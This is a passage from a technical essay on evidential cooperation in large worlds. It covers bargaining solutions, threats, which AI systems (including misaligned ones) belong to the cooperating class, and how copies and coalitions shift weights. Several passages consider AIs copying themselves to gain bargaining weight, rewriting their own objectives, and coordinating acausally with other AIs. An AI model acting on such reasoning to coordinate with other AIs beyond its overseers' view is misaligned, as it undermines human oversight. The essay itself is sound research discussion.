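If agents choose their policies before they know which side of a threat they will be on, the threat point looks less attractive. In Treutlein's example without money transfers, an agent that is equally likely to be either player expects 4 if the players bargain from (3, 3), but only 3.63 if they bargain from (−3, 2). This comparison again assumes that a unit is worth the same in both positions. The CoCo value doesn't reduce the total in this way, but if agents compete to acquire better threats, they all use up resources without producing anything.

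The same commenter worried that if the disagreement point is an equilibrium, an agent has a reason to change its own preferences beforehand so that it genuinely prefers the hostile action. Player 2, for example, could profit by coming to enjoy attacking. The commenter didn't consider this a strong argument, because agents may have reasons to misrepresent or alter their preferences under other bargaining schemes too.

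Another suggestion in the comments was that the disagreement point should reflect what really happens when bargaining breaks down. The advantage is that the parties compare the compromise with an alternative they could actually face. But nobody observes the outcomes of conflicts that people avoid, and the cases in which agreement fails may not be typical. For ECL, the most plausible evidence is the behaviour of agents who have never considered cooperating with distant civilisations. These agents act on their own values and don't threaten anyone beyond their reach.

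### The ROSE value

Treutlein suggests that Diffractor's later proposal, the ROSE value, may help with choosing a disagreement point. It is designed so that players gain nothing from being able to destroy value. Suppose two players in a game can pay each other, and we add a button that lets one of them destroy up to a certain amount of the other's utility. Under ROSE, the button doesn't change the players' shares, no matter how powerful it is or who has it.

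In the simplest case, where only Bob can act and Alice can only pay him, Diffractor shows that a few plausible requirements, including immunity to threats, determine a unique solution. The proposed extension to general two-player games keeps the desired properties, but there is no comparable proof that it is unique. For more than two players, Diffractor's first version of the solution could leave a player with less than that player could guarantee itself, so it had to be replaced.

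A bargaining rule that is immune to threats must also ignore a person's power to withhold goods he has no use for. Suppose Bob has baked a loaf that he will otherwise throw away, and it is worth $4 to Alice. She pays him $2 under the CoCo value but only about a cent under ROSE, which is immune to threats. Throwing the loaf away costs Alice $4 and gains Bob nothing, so it has the same effects as pressing a button that destroys her utility.

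This seems unfair to bakers. One answer is that Alice and Bob should settle the price before he bakes. If the ingredients cost $1, he isn't indifferent at that stage, so she would have to pay him just over $1. That covers his costs but still leaves him almost no profit. This answer also makes the price depend on when the parties are assumed to agree, as the Nash solution did with the cake machines.

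In ordinary bargaining problems, ROSE depends much less on the disagreement point than the other solutions do, so an agent using it could largely avoid choosing between the equilibrium and the threat point. But Diffractor found that threats conditional on the other party's behaviour could still cause trouble, and went on looking for a stronger solution.

ROSE doesn't always give a unique answer either. Some games have several ROSE points, and two parties might each favour a different one. Diffractor tentatively suggested that they bargain again over which point to choose, and repeat this if necessary. Each round should bring the disagreement points closer to the Pareto frontier, until the parties are arguing over very small amounts. But Diffractor was unsure what the disagreement points in these further rounds should be, especially with more than two parties. Agents who can't communicate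 would have to imagine every round themselves, and they would reach the same compromise only if they all chose these disagreement points in the same way.

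## Which AI systems belong to the reference class

The calculations so far started from a given list of parties, but an agent that practises ECL has to draw up that list itself, and it will never observe most of the candidates. In the simplest model that Nguyen and Aldred discuss in *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds*, all agents that practise ECL cooperate with one another. Nguyen and Aldred think it plausible, though, that some of these agents have no influence over others. "Influence" here means only that one agent's choice is evidence about another's, since the agents don't interact causally.

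### Conditions for membership

Take an AI that is deciding whether to count another agent as a party. Four conditions matter:

- The two agents' choices are correlated.
- The other agent reasons in a way that responds to such correlation.
- The other agent cares about something the AI can affect.
- The other agent can affect something the AI cares about.

Whether two choices are correlated depends on how broadly one describes them. In CLR's *Commenting on MSR, Part 2*, Lukas Gloor lists many ways potential cooperators differ, such as how common their values are, how easy those values are to benefit, and how far their civilisation has developed. Two such agents may have no concrete choices in common, but Gloor thinks they can still face the same problem at a more general level, for example when each picks a rule for deciding whom to help.

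To belong to the reference class, an agent must respond to the correlation between its choices and those of others. Two agents may weigh evidence in almost the same way, but if one of them considers only what its acts cause, it will ignore the correlation and look after itself. An agent can respond without endorsing evidential decision theory. Nguyen and Aldred mention functional decision theory, which considers logical connections between agents' choices, as another possible route to cooperation. They also require a genuine effort to build cooperative AI, because a civilisation that makes only a superficial attempt gets evidence that similar civilisations are doing the same.

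The condition about caring excludes agents with purely local goals. An agent that only wants to eat ice cream gains nothing from a distant AI, but one that wants green triangles to exist everywhere, even just because they are funny, can benefit from triangles it will never see. *Implications of ECL* (Finnveden 2023) calls values "universe-wide" if effects on distant worlds would dominate an agent's decisions once it had enough influence there. An agent can have both universe-wide and local values, in which case only the universe-wide ones enter the compromise.

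The last condition is that the other agent has resources and can spend them in some way the AI would value. If the AI is a paperclip maximiser and the other agent wants as few paperclips as possible, each can affect what the other cares about, but no trade over paperclips would benefit both.

Influence can also run in only one direction. In an example from Nguyen and Aldred, agent A influences B, B influences C, and C influences A. Nguyen and Aldred believe that A should help C, the agent that influences it, and not B, the agent it influences. If everyone helps the agent that influences them, A's cooperation makes B more likely to help A. If everyone instead helped the agent they influence, A's cooperation would make B more likely to help C, and A would get nothing in return.

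One-way influence could arise if a distant superintelligence already knows what we do. Our choice may then be fixed from its perspective, so its own choice would give it no further evidence about ours. By the same reasoning as for A, B and C, we would then have no reason to serve its values, even if our choice gave us evidence about its choice.

### Hard cases

The table applies the four conditions to seven kinds of AI. Most of the entries are judgements, and several would change with the details.

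| Candidate | Are the choices correlated? | Does it respond to correlation? | Does it care about what the other can affect? | Can it affect what the other cares about? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of one model | Strongly, on similar inputs | All copies or none | Only if its goals reach beyond its own task | Yes, but copies with identical goals have nothing to trade |
| Differently trained descendants of one model | Less strongly | May vary with training | May vary with training | Yes |
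| AIs from unrelated developers | Unclear | May vary | May vary | Yes, and often by ordinary means |
| Misaligned AIs, as seen by humans | Probably weakly | Perhaps not | Perhaps not | Yes, if they control resources |
| AIs built by distant civilisations | Unclear | Some probably do | Only with universe-wide values | Yes |
| Simulated AIs | Strongly, if the simulation is accurate | As the original does | As the original does | Only through whoever runs the simulation |
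| AIs that never exist | Only hypothetically | Only hypothetically | Only hypothetically | No |

Exact copies are the clearest case of correlation, but they share the same values, so they have nothing to compromise on. If copies of one model pursue different goals, perhaps because they work for different users, they combine similar reasoning with different values, as ECL requires. But a copy that only wants to finish its own user's task doesn't care what happens elsewhere. It may also be wrong to treat an assigned task as a value. If all the copies have the same underlying aims and merely follow different instructions, they are one party.

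The main doubt about differently trained descendants is whether they respond to correlation. In a comment on the Nguyen and Aldred post, Nguyen considers the possibility that an AI's initial decision theory depends on its training. Two descendants could assess most arguments the same way and still disagree about whether correlation gives them a reason to act. Nguyen also worries that an AI might do something that reduces its correlation with other agents before it discovers ECL.

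AIs from unrelated developers learn from much of the same human writing, so they may encounter the same arguments. Whether this makes their decisions correlated is an open question. If they operate on the same planet, they can study each other's behaviour, and an agent with good direct evidence about another learns less about it from its own choice, as in Oesterheld's example of the postal worker. They may not need ECL if they can talk and make agreements.

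Finnveden uses "misaligned AI" to mean AI whose values are very different from what its makers intended. He expects human decisions to be weaker evidence about such AIs than about evolved aliens, because the AIs' minds and decisions are probably less similar to ours. A misaligned AI's decisions might be stronger evidence about other misaligned AIs, since they might resemble it closely. So whether misaligned AIs belong to the reference class depends on which agent is making the decision.

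Distant civilisations may build AIs that share their makers' values. Finnveden doesn't count these AIs as a separate group, because helping them is the same as helping their makers. If a civilisation loses control of its AI, the AI's values have to be considered separately.

A simulated AI is hard to place in the reference class because its choice matters outside the simulation only if whoever runs the simulation acts on the result. An accurate simulation chooses as the original AI does, and if it also has the original's values, it has no separate claim to a share of the compromise. The person running the simulation might have different values and use the result to decide how to act, but that would be the kind of acausal trade in which one party models the other.

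In a large universe, an AI that nobody built here may well exist somewhere else. Finnveden makes a similar point about a struggle between two factions on one planet. The losing side probably won somewhere else, and an agent can cooperate with its supporters there. The harder case is an AI that exists nowhere. It can't do anything for anyone, and whether it still belongs to the reference class depends on when agents are supposed to make their agreement.

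### Beliefs about types

So far, an agent has either been in the reference class or out of it. Treutlein's model uses probabilities instead. Each agent has a *type*, which specifies its values and circumstances. All agents start from a common prior probability distribution over types, and each then learns its own type. An agent of type *t* then assigns probability *p*(*t*′ | *t*) to any particular other agent having type *t*′.

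Treutlein assumes that utilities add up across agents and that only an agent's type matters, not which universe it inhabits. When there are very many agents, what an agent produces for itself is a negligible part of the total. Its expected utility is then proportional to

Σ *p*(*t*′ | *t*) × *u*(*t*′, *t*),

where *u*(*t*′, *t*) is what an agent of type *t*′ produces for an agent of type *t*, and the sum runs over all types *t*′, including *t* itself. A compromise benefits type *t* if the expected help from other types exceeds the expected loss when agents of type *t* stop working only for themselves.

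Suppose there are two types of agent, and an agent that compromises loses 1 unit by its own values and produces 2 units for the other type. An agent that thinks 60% of the others share its type and 40% don't expects to gain 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 and lose 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, so the compromise is worthwhile. If it thought only 30% were of the other type, it would expect to gain 0.6 and lose 0.7.

Treutlein also considers a version of the model in which agents are unsure whether others reason superrationally or are similar enough to be correlated, but concludes that one can incorporate these doubts into the beliefs about types. If the agent in the example thinks that only half of the agents of the other type qualify, it can treat its 40% belief as 20%. The expected gain then falls to 0.4, and the compromise is no longer worthwhile. But the agent must also consider how many agents of its own type qualify.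 If only half do, the expected loss falls to 0.3 and the compromise is worthwhile again. The decision therefore depends on how the doubt about other types compares with the doubt about one's own.

Membership is therefore a matter of degree. The effect on the compromise utility function is less obvious. The agents maximise a sum of the types' expected utilities, each multiplied by a weight *w*. An agent of type *t*′ controls only its own actions, and what those actions add to the sum is

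Σ *w*ₜ × *p*(*t*′ | *t*) × *u*(*t*′, *t*),

where the sum now runs over the types *t* that it could benefit. When it acts, it should therefore give type *t* a weight of *w*ₜ × *p*(*t*′ | *t*), which is larger the more common type *t* believes agents like it to be. If both types in the example have the same *w* and each gives 60% to its own type, each agent counts its own values at 0.6 and the other's at 0.4. Both maximise one shared sum, but they apply opposite weights to the results of their own actions. An agent that learned only the *w*'s wouldn't know what to do. It would also need to know what the other types believe.

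This model can't easily represent one-way influence, where A influences B but B has no influence over A. If agents share a common prior and differ only in type, then whenever type 1 assigns some probability to meeting type 2, type 2 must assign some probability to meeting type 1. So if these beliefs are also used to represent similarity between agents, influence has to run in both directions.

### Before and after an agent knows its own type

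An AI's own type is evidence about the types of other AIs. Suppose two hypotheses about a universe full of AIs are equally likely. In one, 90% are type 1 and 10% are type 2, and in the other, the proportions are reversed. An AI that learns it is type 1 should become 90% confident that type 1 is the majority. It then expects 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 10% = 82% of the others to share its type. A type 2 AI should be equally confident that type 2 is the majority. As Finnveden notes in *Asymmetric ECL*, agents can rationally disagree about which type is more common because each has updated on its own existence.

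With the same costs and benefits as before, each AI now expects to gain 0.18 × 2 = 0.36 and lose 0.82, so neither type wants to compromise. But suppose a type 1 AI evaluates the compromise by its own values without updating on its existence. Universal compromise is worth 0.1 × 2 − 0.9 = −0.7 per agent to type 1 if type 1 is the majority, and 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.7 if it is the minority. The average is 0.5, and it is the same for type 2, so both types would accept the compromise.

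Going back to the prior also removes the opposite weights. Every type then uses the same probabilities for how common each type is, so the beliefs no longer change the ratio of the weights, and all agents apply the same *w*'s to the results of their own actions. Agents that set aside what they know about themselves can therefore more easily reach a single compromise utility function, in the simple sense of an objective that every agent can apply directly to those results.

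Gloor discusses a similar proposal called "updateless compromise", in which agents set the weights as if they had committed to them before learning how well placed each value system would be. Gloor gives the example of two brothers sharing a pizza. As with Oesterheld's cake machines, each brother expects to do better if they agree beforehand that whoever turns out to be hungrier gets more. An updateless compromise could likewise give more to value systems that turn out to be easy to benefit. Normalising utilities by variance, using what agents know now, would instead compensate value systems that are hard to benefit.

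Advance agreements might even extend the reference class to an AI that exists nowhere. Suppose a training process was equally likely to produce either of two AIs, and each would have agreed in advance to give the other's values some weight. Once one of them exists, the other can offer it nothing, but an updateless AI would still keep the agreement. In a related case, Nguyen finds it plausible that a civilisation that succeeds in aligning its AI might give some weight to the values of civilisations that failed. Nguyen is unsure whether the civilisation would have to commit to this before learning whether it had succeeded, or whether updatelessness would lead it to give them weight even without a prior commitment.

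Gloor is sceptical of updateless compromise, partly because it is unclear where the point of precommitment should be. It could be when an agent first understands enough decision theory to see the benefits, or a "logical prior" from before anyone has worked out which values are easy to benefit, an idea Gloor admits to not understanding. Different points generally give different weights. Gloor also doubts there is a true original position. Most agents have a rough idea of whether their values would benefit, and an agent that commits because it expects to win can't infer that those who expect to lose will commit too.

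### Whether agents correlate mainly with those who share their values

DiGiovanni's 2025 argument is that ECL may give humans and early AIs very little practical guidance, and probably advanced superintelligences too. DiGiovanni sketches a model of decision-making on which agents plausibly correlate much more with those who share their values than with those who don't. One can set out the case for ignoring other agents' values as follows:

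1. An agent has a superrational reason to help other values only insofar as its doing so is evidence that agents with those values will help in return.
2. Its choice is much stronger evidence about agents who share its own values.
3. When it compromises, it should therefore expect many agents with its own values to compromise too, which is a loss by those values, and only a few agents with other values to do so.
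4. Unless agents can help others far more cheaply than they can help themselves, the expected loss exceeds the expected gain.

If all this is right, the agent should act almost as it would without ECL. The reference class might still contain many agents, but most of those with significant weight would already share the agent's goals.

DiGiovanni's claim is the second step. Finnveden considers an argument for it, without fully accepting it. Agents already have evidence from other people's behavior about how people in general respond to the case for ECL. On this argument, what an agent learns from its own choice may mostly concern agents that are especially similar to it in especially similar situations, and having the same values may be an important part of that similarity.

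The remaining steps are a matter of arithmetic, which Finnveden works out in *Asymmetric ECL*. One group of AIs wants paperclips and another wants staples. Each paperclip AI can make six staples for every paperclip it gives up, and each staple AI can make one paperclip for every staple it gives up. Let *c* be how much more likely one agent is to cooperate, by another's lights, if that other agent cooperates. When there are many agents on both sides and they can adjust how much they give, a deal that both groups want exists if

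(*c* between groups, as seen by one side × *c* between groups, as seen by the other) × 6 > (*c* within the first group × *c* within the second).

The 6 is the product of what each side can give per unit it gives up, 6 × 1. The number of agents in each group cancels out because a deal can be uneven enough to offset any difference in group size. If *c* is 0.1 between groups and 0.2 within them, the left side is 0.06 and the right side is 0.04, so a deal is possible. If *c* within each group is 0.5 instead, the right side is 0.25 and no deal is possible.

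A single paperclip AI and a single staple AI with the same between-group figure of 0.1 couldn't make a deal either. Each would bear the full loss from its own cooperation, so the right side would be 1. With many agents, one agent's own sacrifice hardly matters, and the loss comes from the 20% increase in cooperation within its own group. Weak correlation overall therefore does no harm by itself, and halving every *c* would leave the result unchanged. DiGiovanni's point concerns the ratio, so ECL's defenders can't answer it by saying that the universe contains enormous numbers of agents.

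Finnveden gives a reason to expect the ratio to be close to one. The argument for caring about other agents' values is nearly the same whatever one's own values are, so an agent's response to it should be about equally informative about everyone who considers it. People who mainly want to create good futures have thought about ECL in similar ways to people who mainly want to prevent suffering, which gives this some support. Weighing both sides, Finnveden guesses that one's choices are at least 10% as much evidence about people with different values as about people with the same values. If the figure were exactly 10% in both directions, a deal would require each side to be able to give the other, on average, ten times what it gives up.

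In *How ECL changes the value of interventions that broadly benefit distant civilizations*, Finnveden guesses that a random civilisation's values might overlap with ours by about 18%, leaving out local values and misaligned AIs. Finnveden also guesses that our influence over civilisations that don't share our values might be a third as strong as over those that do. A benefit to a random civilisation is then worth 0.18 + 0.82 × ⅓, or about 45% as much as the same benefit to our own values, compared with 18% without ECL. If our influence over civilisations that don't share our values were only a hundredth as strong, as a supporter of DiGiovanni might suggest, the figure would be 19%. Finnveden calls the inputs terrible but is more confident in the broad conclusion that ECL makes helping such civilisations between 1.5 and 10 times as important.

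Finnveden cites an essay on wagers for further discussion of how the two kinds of influence compare. A reader objected that the essay's wager favours acting as if one is correlated with agents other than exact copies, but that these agents may still share one's values. The wager therefore gives no reason to expect correlation with agents whose values differ.

A more direct reply to DiGiovanni is that agents with different values may face the same choice. Nguyen and Aldred are optimistic that agents can make a very general commitment to do their best for the combined values of everyone they practise ECL with. If they can, and if agents with different values are in reasonably similar positions when deciding whether to commit, the differences between their concrete options no longer matter. A paperclip AI and a staple AI would both be deciding whether to adopt the compromise.

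A commenter on their post objected that intending now to help a broad range of values doesn't make one's future self do so. When helping would require a sacrifice, the future self decides again, and that decision is evidence about agents in the same concrete situation. The future self knows it isn't simply maximising a broad range of values, so its choice is weak evidence of whether others made the original commitment. This objection is serious for humans, who can't easily bind themselves, but it has less force against an AI that can rewrite its own objective, because no future self with the old values would be left to reconsider. However, an agent with particular values still makes the choice to rewrite, so DiGiovanni's doubt about correlation applies to that choice too.

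Who is right therefore depends on what general commitments are available and how much an agent's values affect its willingness to make them. Nobody has measured either for the kinds of agent involved. Finnveden's formula does show that DiGiovanni's conclusion could hold for some agents but not others, since agents who differ greatly in what they can provide with little sacrifice could still trade when agents with similar opportunities couldn't.

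### Why agents may draw up different lists

Even if correlation extended to every value system, an agent might have good reason to leave most of them out of the compromise. Gloor notes that finding ways to benefit three hundred value systems takes much longer than finding ways to benefit three. Adding parties also reduces the share of attention each can expect from the others. The gains come from shared priorities and from each agent doing what it is best placed to do, so adding more parties doesn't necessarily increase them. With unlimited computing power, the most inclusive compromise would give the highest gains, but real agents have limited computing power.

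Gloor suggests that humans should cooperate mostly with the value systems they already know on Earth, because they are well placed to help those. If distant civilisations follow the same rule, they will help the value systems *they* know. This is a reasonable division of labour, but each civilisation then computes weights from its own list of value systems, so they use the same method and get different compromise utility functions.

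Correlation that fades gradually has the same effect. Suppose AI 1 is strongly correlated with AI 2, and AI 2 with AI 3, but AIs 1 and 3 are hardly correlated. If each includes only itself and those it is strongly correlated with, AI 1 includes AIs 1 and 2, AI 2 includes all three, and AI 3 includes AIs 2 and 3. They could avoid this by treating all three as parties to one bargaining problem and letting the weaker correlations reduce what each expects to gain, as in Treutlein's model. But this requires each AI to know the others' beliefs about correlation. Finnveden's calculations likewise assume that everyone's beliefs are common knowledge, although Finnveden is hopeful that some variation and uncertainty wouldn't ruin the chance to cooperate.

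### What tests of language models can show

Researchers can study some of these conditions in existing language models. Nguyen suggests using benchmarks to examine how models' behaviour and their views on decision theory change under different conditions, and how their competence in decision theory grows compared with their other abilities.

One could test responsiveness by having a model play the prisoner's dilemma against opponents described as a copy of itself, a different model or an unrelated program, with the payoffs held fixed. If the model cooperates much more often with copies, it may be responding to correlation. Or it may have learned from its training data that cooperating with a copy is the expected answer, or it may favour systems like itself. Varying the payoffs and the wording would help separate these explanations. The test would still provide little evidence about DiGiovanni's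 argument unless the opponents also had different goals.

A model's statements about decision theory are even weaker evidence. Gloor warns of "superrationalizing", in which an agent thinks it follows one rule but another guides its behaviour. An agent with popular values might be content with crude reasoning about the compromise, because such reasoning tends to favour popular values. It would be wrong to expect agents with unpopular values to be equally content. Correlation depends on the reasoning that produces the choice, and two systems can describe their reasoning in the same words but choose in different ways.

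Frequencies of cooperation don't measure the correlation that matters either. Nguyen and Aldred quote the philosopher Arif Ahmed's distinction between statistical correlations and the deciding agent's conditional beliefs. Evidential decision theory relies on those beliefs. Suppose an AI thinks it equally likely that systems like it cooperate 90% of the time or 10% of the time, and that their choices are independent once the rate is fixed. If it cooperates, it should become 90% confident in the higher rate and expect a similar system to cooperate with a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. If it defects, that probability is 18%, so its choice is strong evidence about what the other system does.

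If the AI then reads a large study that puts the cooperation rate at 90%, it will expect the other system to cooperate with 90% probability regardless of its own choice, so that choice no longer gives it evidence about what the other system will do. The systems behave as they did before, but this AI has lost its superrational reason to cooperate. Finnveden describes the general danger that agents who use evidential decision theory can influence only what they haven't yet learned about, and suggests that developers might do well to steer the first capable AIs away from such questions until both humans and AIs can handle them better.

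## How members are counted and whether they would stay

Agents who agree on which agents belong to the reference class can still disagree about how many parties it contains. A thousand AIs with identical values could count as a thousand parties or as one. The Nash solution multiplies the gains of all the parties, so the count affects the compromise. A group that gets too little from the compromise may do better on its own, and so have no reason to take part.

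### Two players with the same values

Treutlein describes three players who each produce 1 unit of utility on their own. Players 1 and 2 have the same utility function, so each also benefits from what the other produces, which makes the disagreement point (2, 2, 1). Cooperation adds one more unit, which the players can divide between the shared goal and player 3's goal.

If a share *s* goes to the shared goal, players 1 and 2 each gain *s* and player 3 gains 1 − *s*. The Nash solution maximizes the product of these gains, *s* × *s* × (1 − *s*), which is largest when *s* is two-thirds, so the outcome is (2.67, 2.67, 1.33). Treutlein's paper gives 2.3 for player 3, apparently a slip, since player 3 starts with 1 and can gain at most 1. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, all three players gain equally because they have the same maximum gain, so the outcome is (2.5, 2.5, 1.5).

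Treutlein counts this against the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. If players 1 and 2 had wanted different things, each of the three players would have received a third of the surplus, so the first two would have received two-thirds between them. It seems wrong that they should get less because they agree. But one can also describe the example as a conflict between two goals, one of which gets twice as much because it has two supporters. The second supporter in Treutlein's example at least produces something, and the case for counting a supporter separately is much weaker if it adds nothing.

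Suppose Alice, who has 10 units of resources to Bob's 5, is an AI that divides herself into *n* copies. Each copy has her values and an equal share of her resources. The copies can do exactly what she could do before, and the disagreement point for the two sets of values is still (10, 3.16). But if each copy counts as a party, Alice's gain now appears *n* times in the Nash product. Bob's weight *t*, relative to the copies' combined weight, is the positive solution of

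(2*n* + 1)*t*² − *n*√10 *t* − 5 = 0.

| Copies of Alice | Bob's weight | Outcome (Alice's values, Bob's values) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.92 | (11.31, 3.84) |
| 2 | 1.82 | (11.70, 3.63) |
| 10 | 1.65 | (12.28, 3.30) |
| 100 | 1.59 | (12.48, 3.18) |

As the number of copies grows, Bob's weight approaches 1.58, the weight at which he gains nothing from the compromise. The Kalai-Smorodinsky weights don't change, because every copy has the same maximum gain as Alice.

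If Bob can copy himself too, the advantage disappears. With equal numbers of copies, both gains have the same exponent in the product, and his weight returns to 1.92. Agents who reason alike should expect this. Treutlein mentions a similar argument by Oesterheld about moral advocacy, in which an agent who promotes its own values gets evidence that others are promoting theirs, so the efforts may cancel out. If copying uses up resources, everyone ends up worse off than if nobody had copied themselves.

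This reply assumes that Alice and Bob can both copy themselves. If Alice is software and Bob is a human civilisation, her decision to copy herself is no evidence that he will do the same. Bob would also have a reason to reject any rule that counts copies separately and, as with range normalisation, Alice's acceptance of the rule would be little evidence that he would accept it.

### The joint-bargaining paradox

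Under the Nash solution, members gain by copying themselves for the same reason that they lose by merging. Suppose three people can share a dollar if they all agree, and get nothing otherwise. Each gets a third. If two of them bargain as one party, they get half between them, or a quarter each. John Harsanyi pointed out this result, which economists call the joint-bargaining paradox or the Harsanyi paradox.

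*Nash bargaining solution with coalitions and the joint bargaining paradox* generalises the Nash solution by treating a coalition as a single institutional player whose preferences combine those of its members. Under this solution, forming a coalition doesn't benefit its members in pure bargaining, where nobody gets any surplus unless everyone agrees, but it can in other situations.

The paradox depends on the assumption that a bloc counts as one player. Vidal-Puga (2012), in *The Harsanyi paradox and the “right to talk” in bargaining among coalitions*, studies a bargaining process in which every player has the same chance of making a proposal, whether or not they have joined a coalition, so each coalition's weight is proportional to its size. In the dollar example, the bloc of two gets two-thirds, so its members lose nothing by merging. Vidal-Puga shows that the paradox disappears in all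 convex games, where a player adds at least as much to a larger group as to a smaller group within it.

In Treutlein's example, the Kalai-Smorodinsky outcome is what the Nash solution would give if players 1 and 2 merged into one party. An agent using the Nash solution will therefore favour (2.5, 2.5, 1.5) if it treats values as the parties, and (2.67, 2.67, 1.33) if it treats individuals as the parties.

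Lensberg's renegotiation axiom, usually called consistency or multilateral stability, relates bargaining problems with different numbers of parties, but it doesn't settle how to count duplicates. It lets the agents set a party aside only after fixing what that party gets. An agent that counts two duplicates as one leaves a party out altogether, which the axiom doesn't cover.

When two players have the same utility function, fixing one player's utility also fixes the other's. If player 1 keeps 2.67, player 2 must also have 2.67, and there is nothing to renegotiate. The same is true of 2.5. Both outcomes pass the consistency test, so it can't determine whether duplicates should count once or twice.

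### Weighting types by population

With large populations, the natural parties are types of agent, which raises the question of whether more common types should count for more. In another of Treutlein's examples, three-quarters of a very large population are type 1 and a quarter are type 2. Agents of both types have the same opportunities, and each can work for either type's values or both, with diminishing returns. If we scale utility so that a type gets 1 unit when the whole population works for it, the Pareto frontier is a quarter of a circle, *x*₁² + *x*₂² = 1. Without a compromise, each agent works for its own type, which gives utilities of (0.75, 0.25).

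Treutlein uses a version of the Nash solution in which each type's gain has an exponent equal to the type's share of the population:

(*x*₁ − 0.75)^¾ × (*x*₂ − 0.25)^¼

One could instead give both types the same exponent. On a circular frontier, the relative weights are simply the ratio of the two coordinates, so we can read them off the outcomes:

| How types count | Outcome | Gains | Weights (type 1 : type 2) |
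|---|---|---|---|
| Each type once | (0.88, 0.48) | (0.13, 0.23) | 1.8 : 1 |
| Each type once, with type 1 split into two types | (0.91, 0.42) | (0.16, 0.17) | 2.2 : 1 |
| By population | (0.92, 0.39) | (0.17, 0.14) | 2.4 : 1 |

The majority has more weight even when each type counts once, because more agents work for it by default and so it starts from a higher disagreement utility. With population weights, its size also matters through the exponents. Neither method gives the 3 to 1 ratio that would result from weighting every agent's utility equally in the sum.

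The second row shows the main problem with counting types. Suppose type 1 agents are split into two types over a trivial difference, such as what they call themselves, though both have the same values and options. If each type counts once, the majority's relative weight rises from 1.8 to 2.2. With population weights, the two halves have exponents of three-eighths each, which add up to the original three-quarters, so nothing changes. Treutlein regards this immunity to relabelling as desirable, and also finds population weights reasonable on grounds of fairness, since a more common type can expect to inhabit more of the universe. Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten derived these weights for two-player games with incomplete information.

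Immunity to relabelling matters because real value systems don't divide neatly into types. Treutlein leaves open whether they form a few clusters or there are as many types as agents. If each type counts equally, the compromise depends on how finely an agent divides value systems into types, and two agents could easily divide them differently.

Population weights give the same result as counting every individual, so Alice can still increase her weight by copying herself. One remedy is to use prior probabilities fixed before anyone acts, so that later copying makes no difference. But if the prior reflects how many copies each type is likely to make, it still gives more weight to types that are likely to make many.

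Another possibility is to weight parties by the resources they control. Alice has two-thirds of the resources, so her gain would have twice the exponent of Bob's, and his weight would be 1.82 however many copies she made. But her resources would then count twice, since they already raise her disagreement utility.

In CLR's post on cooperation heuristics, Gloor says an ideal reasoner would first weight each value system by how common it is among superrational agents and how influential those agents are, then adjust the weights until everyone gains about equally. For humans, Gloor proposes counting the people on Earth who hold each value system and take this kind of cooperation seriously, then flattening the distribution to allow for founder effects and other accidents of history. This requires guessing how common each value system would have been if history had gone differently, and other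 civilisations would have to make the same kind of guess about their own histories.

### A subgroup that would rather leave

Counting the parties correctly still doesn't ensure that they contribute. The Nash solution uses the joint feasible set, which shows what the parties can achieve together but not which of them does the work. Treutlein constructs a case in which this matters. Each player chooses one option, or divides its effort between several, and everyone's utility is the sum of the contributions:

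| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 contributes | (3, 0, 0) | (2.5, 2.5, 0) | (2, 2, 2) |
| Player 2 contributes | (0, 3, 0) | (2.5, 2.5, 0) | (2, 2, 2) |
| Player 3 contributes | (0, 0, 3) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | Same as option 2 |

If all players pursue their own values, they all choose option 1 and the payoffs are (3, 3, 3). Players 1 and 2 can help each other at little loss to themselves with option 2, and they can help player 3 with option 3. Player 3 has little to offer in return, because it must give up 3 units to provide the others with half a unit each.

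The Nash outcome is (4.33, 4.33, 5.67), with weights of 2:2:1. Players 1 and 2 put two-thirds of their effort into option 3 and the rest into option 2, while player 3 keeps choosing option 1. Player 3 gains twice as much as either of the others without changing its behaviour. But players 1 and 2 would leave, because they could get 5 each by cooperating without player 3, using weights of 1:1:0. They would also leave under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives (4.5, 4.5, 5) if every feasible outcome counts towards the ideals.

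Game theorists say an outcome is in the *core* if no group can make all its members better off by acting on its own. One such outcome here is (5, 5, 3). Player 3 gets exactly 3 in every core outcome, because if players 1 and 2 did enough to raise player 3's utility above 3, they could both do better by stopping. A compromise that no group would leave therefore gives player 3 no reason to join.

The instability can't be seen from the weights in this example. With weights of 2:2:1, options 2 and 3 both score 10 for players 1 and 2, so (5, 5, 3) has the same weighted sum as the Nash outcome. All three players could maximise the same compromise utility function while players 1 and 2 still broke every tie against player 3. On a curved frontier there would be no tie, so moving to a stable outcome would mean changing the weights.

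Treutlein thinks stability is important for ECL because superrational agents seem free to cooperate with only some of the others. If the compromise among everyone is unstable, each agent also has to work out which smaller group to join and reach the same conclusion as the rest of that group.

But agents who didn't yet know which player they would be might want to keep player 3, because their average utility is 4.78 at the Nash outcome and 4.33 at (5, 5, 3), if a unit is worth the same in every position. Players 1 and 2 would then be honouring an agreement that turned out to make them worse off. Without such an agreement, player 3 can't discourage them from leaving, since it contributes nothing to them whether they stay or leave.

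Some parties should be kept even though they give one nothing directly. Treutlein points out that player 1 might benefit player 2, player 2 benefit player 3, and player 3 benefit player 1. No two of them could trade alone, but all three gain if they all cooperate. The core handles this case correctly because it is defined by what each group of players can achieve together.

The core doesn't protect Bob from Alice's copies. Every copy has the same utility function, so Bob and a copy can't both do better than they do at a Pareto optimal outcome. Without Bob, the copies get only 10. So the resulting compromise is in the core however many copies Alice makes.

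### When nobody's default is safe

In that example, a stable outcome at least left everyone with what they would have had without a compromise. Treutlein gives another in which this is impossible. Players 1 and 2 each have a private goal, and they also share a common goal. Player 3 happens to benefit when they pursue their private goals:

| | Private goal | Common goal | Helping player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
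| Player 1 contributes | (5, 0, 5) | (4, 4, 0) | (3, 3, 6) |
| Player 2 contributes | (0, 5, 5) | (4, 4, 0) | (3, 3, 6) |
| Player 3 contributes | (0, 0, 5) | – | – |

If everyone pursues their private goals, the result is (5, 5, 15). If this Nash equilibrium is the disagreement point, the Nash bargaining solution has players 1 and 2 devote themselves to helping player 3, which makes all three better off, at (6, 6, 17). But players 1 and 2 can get 8 each by pursuing their common goal instead, which leaves player 3 with 5.

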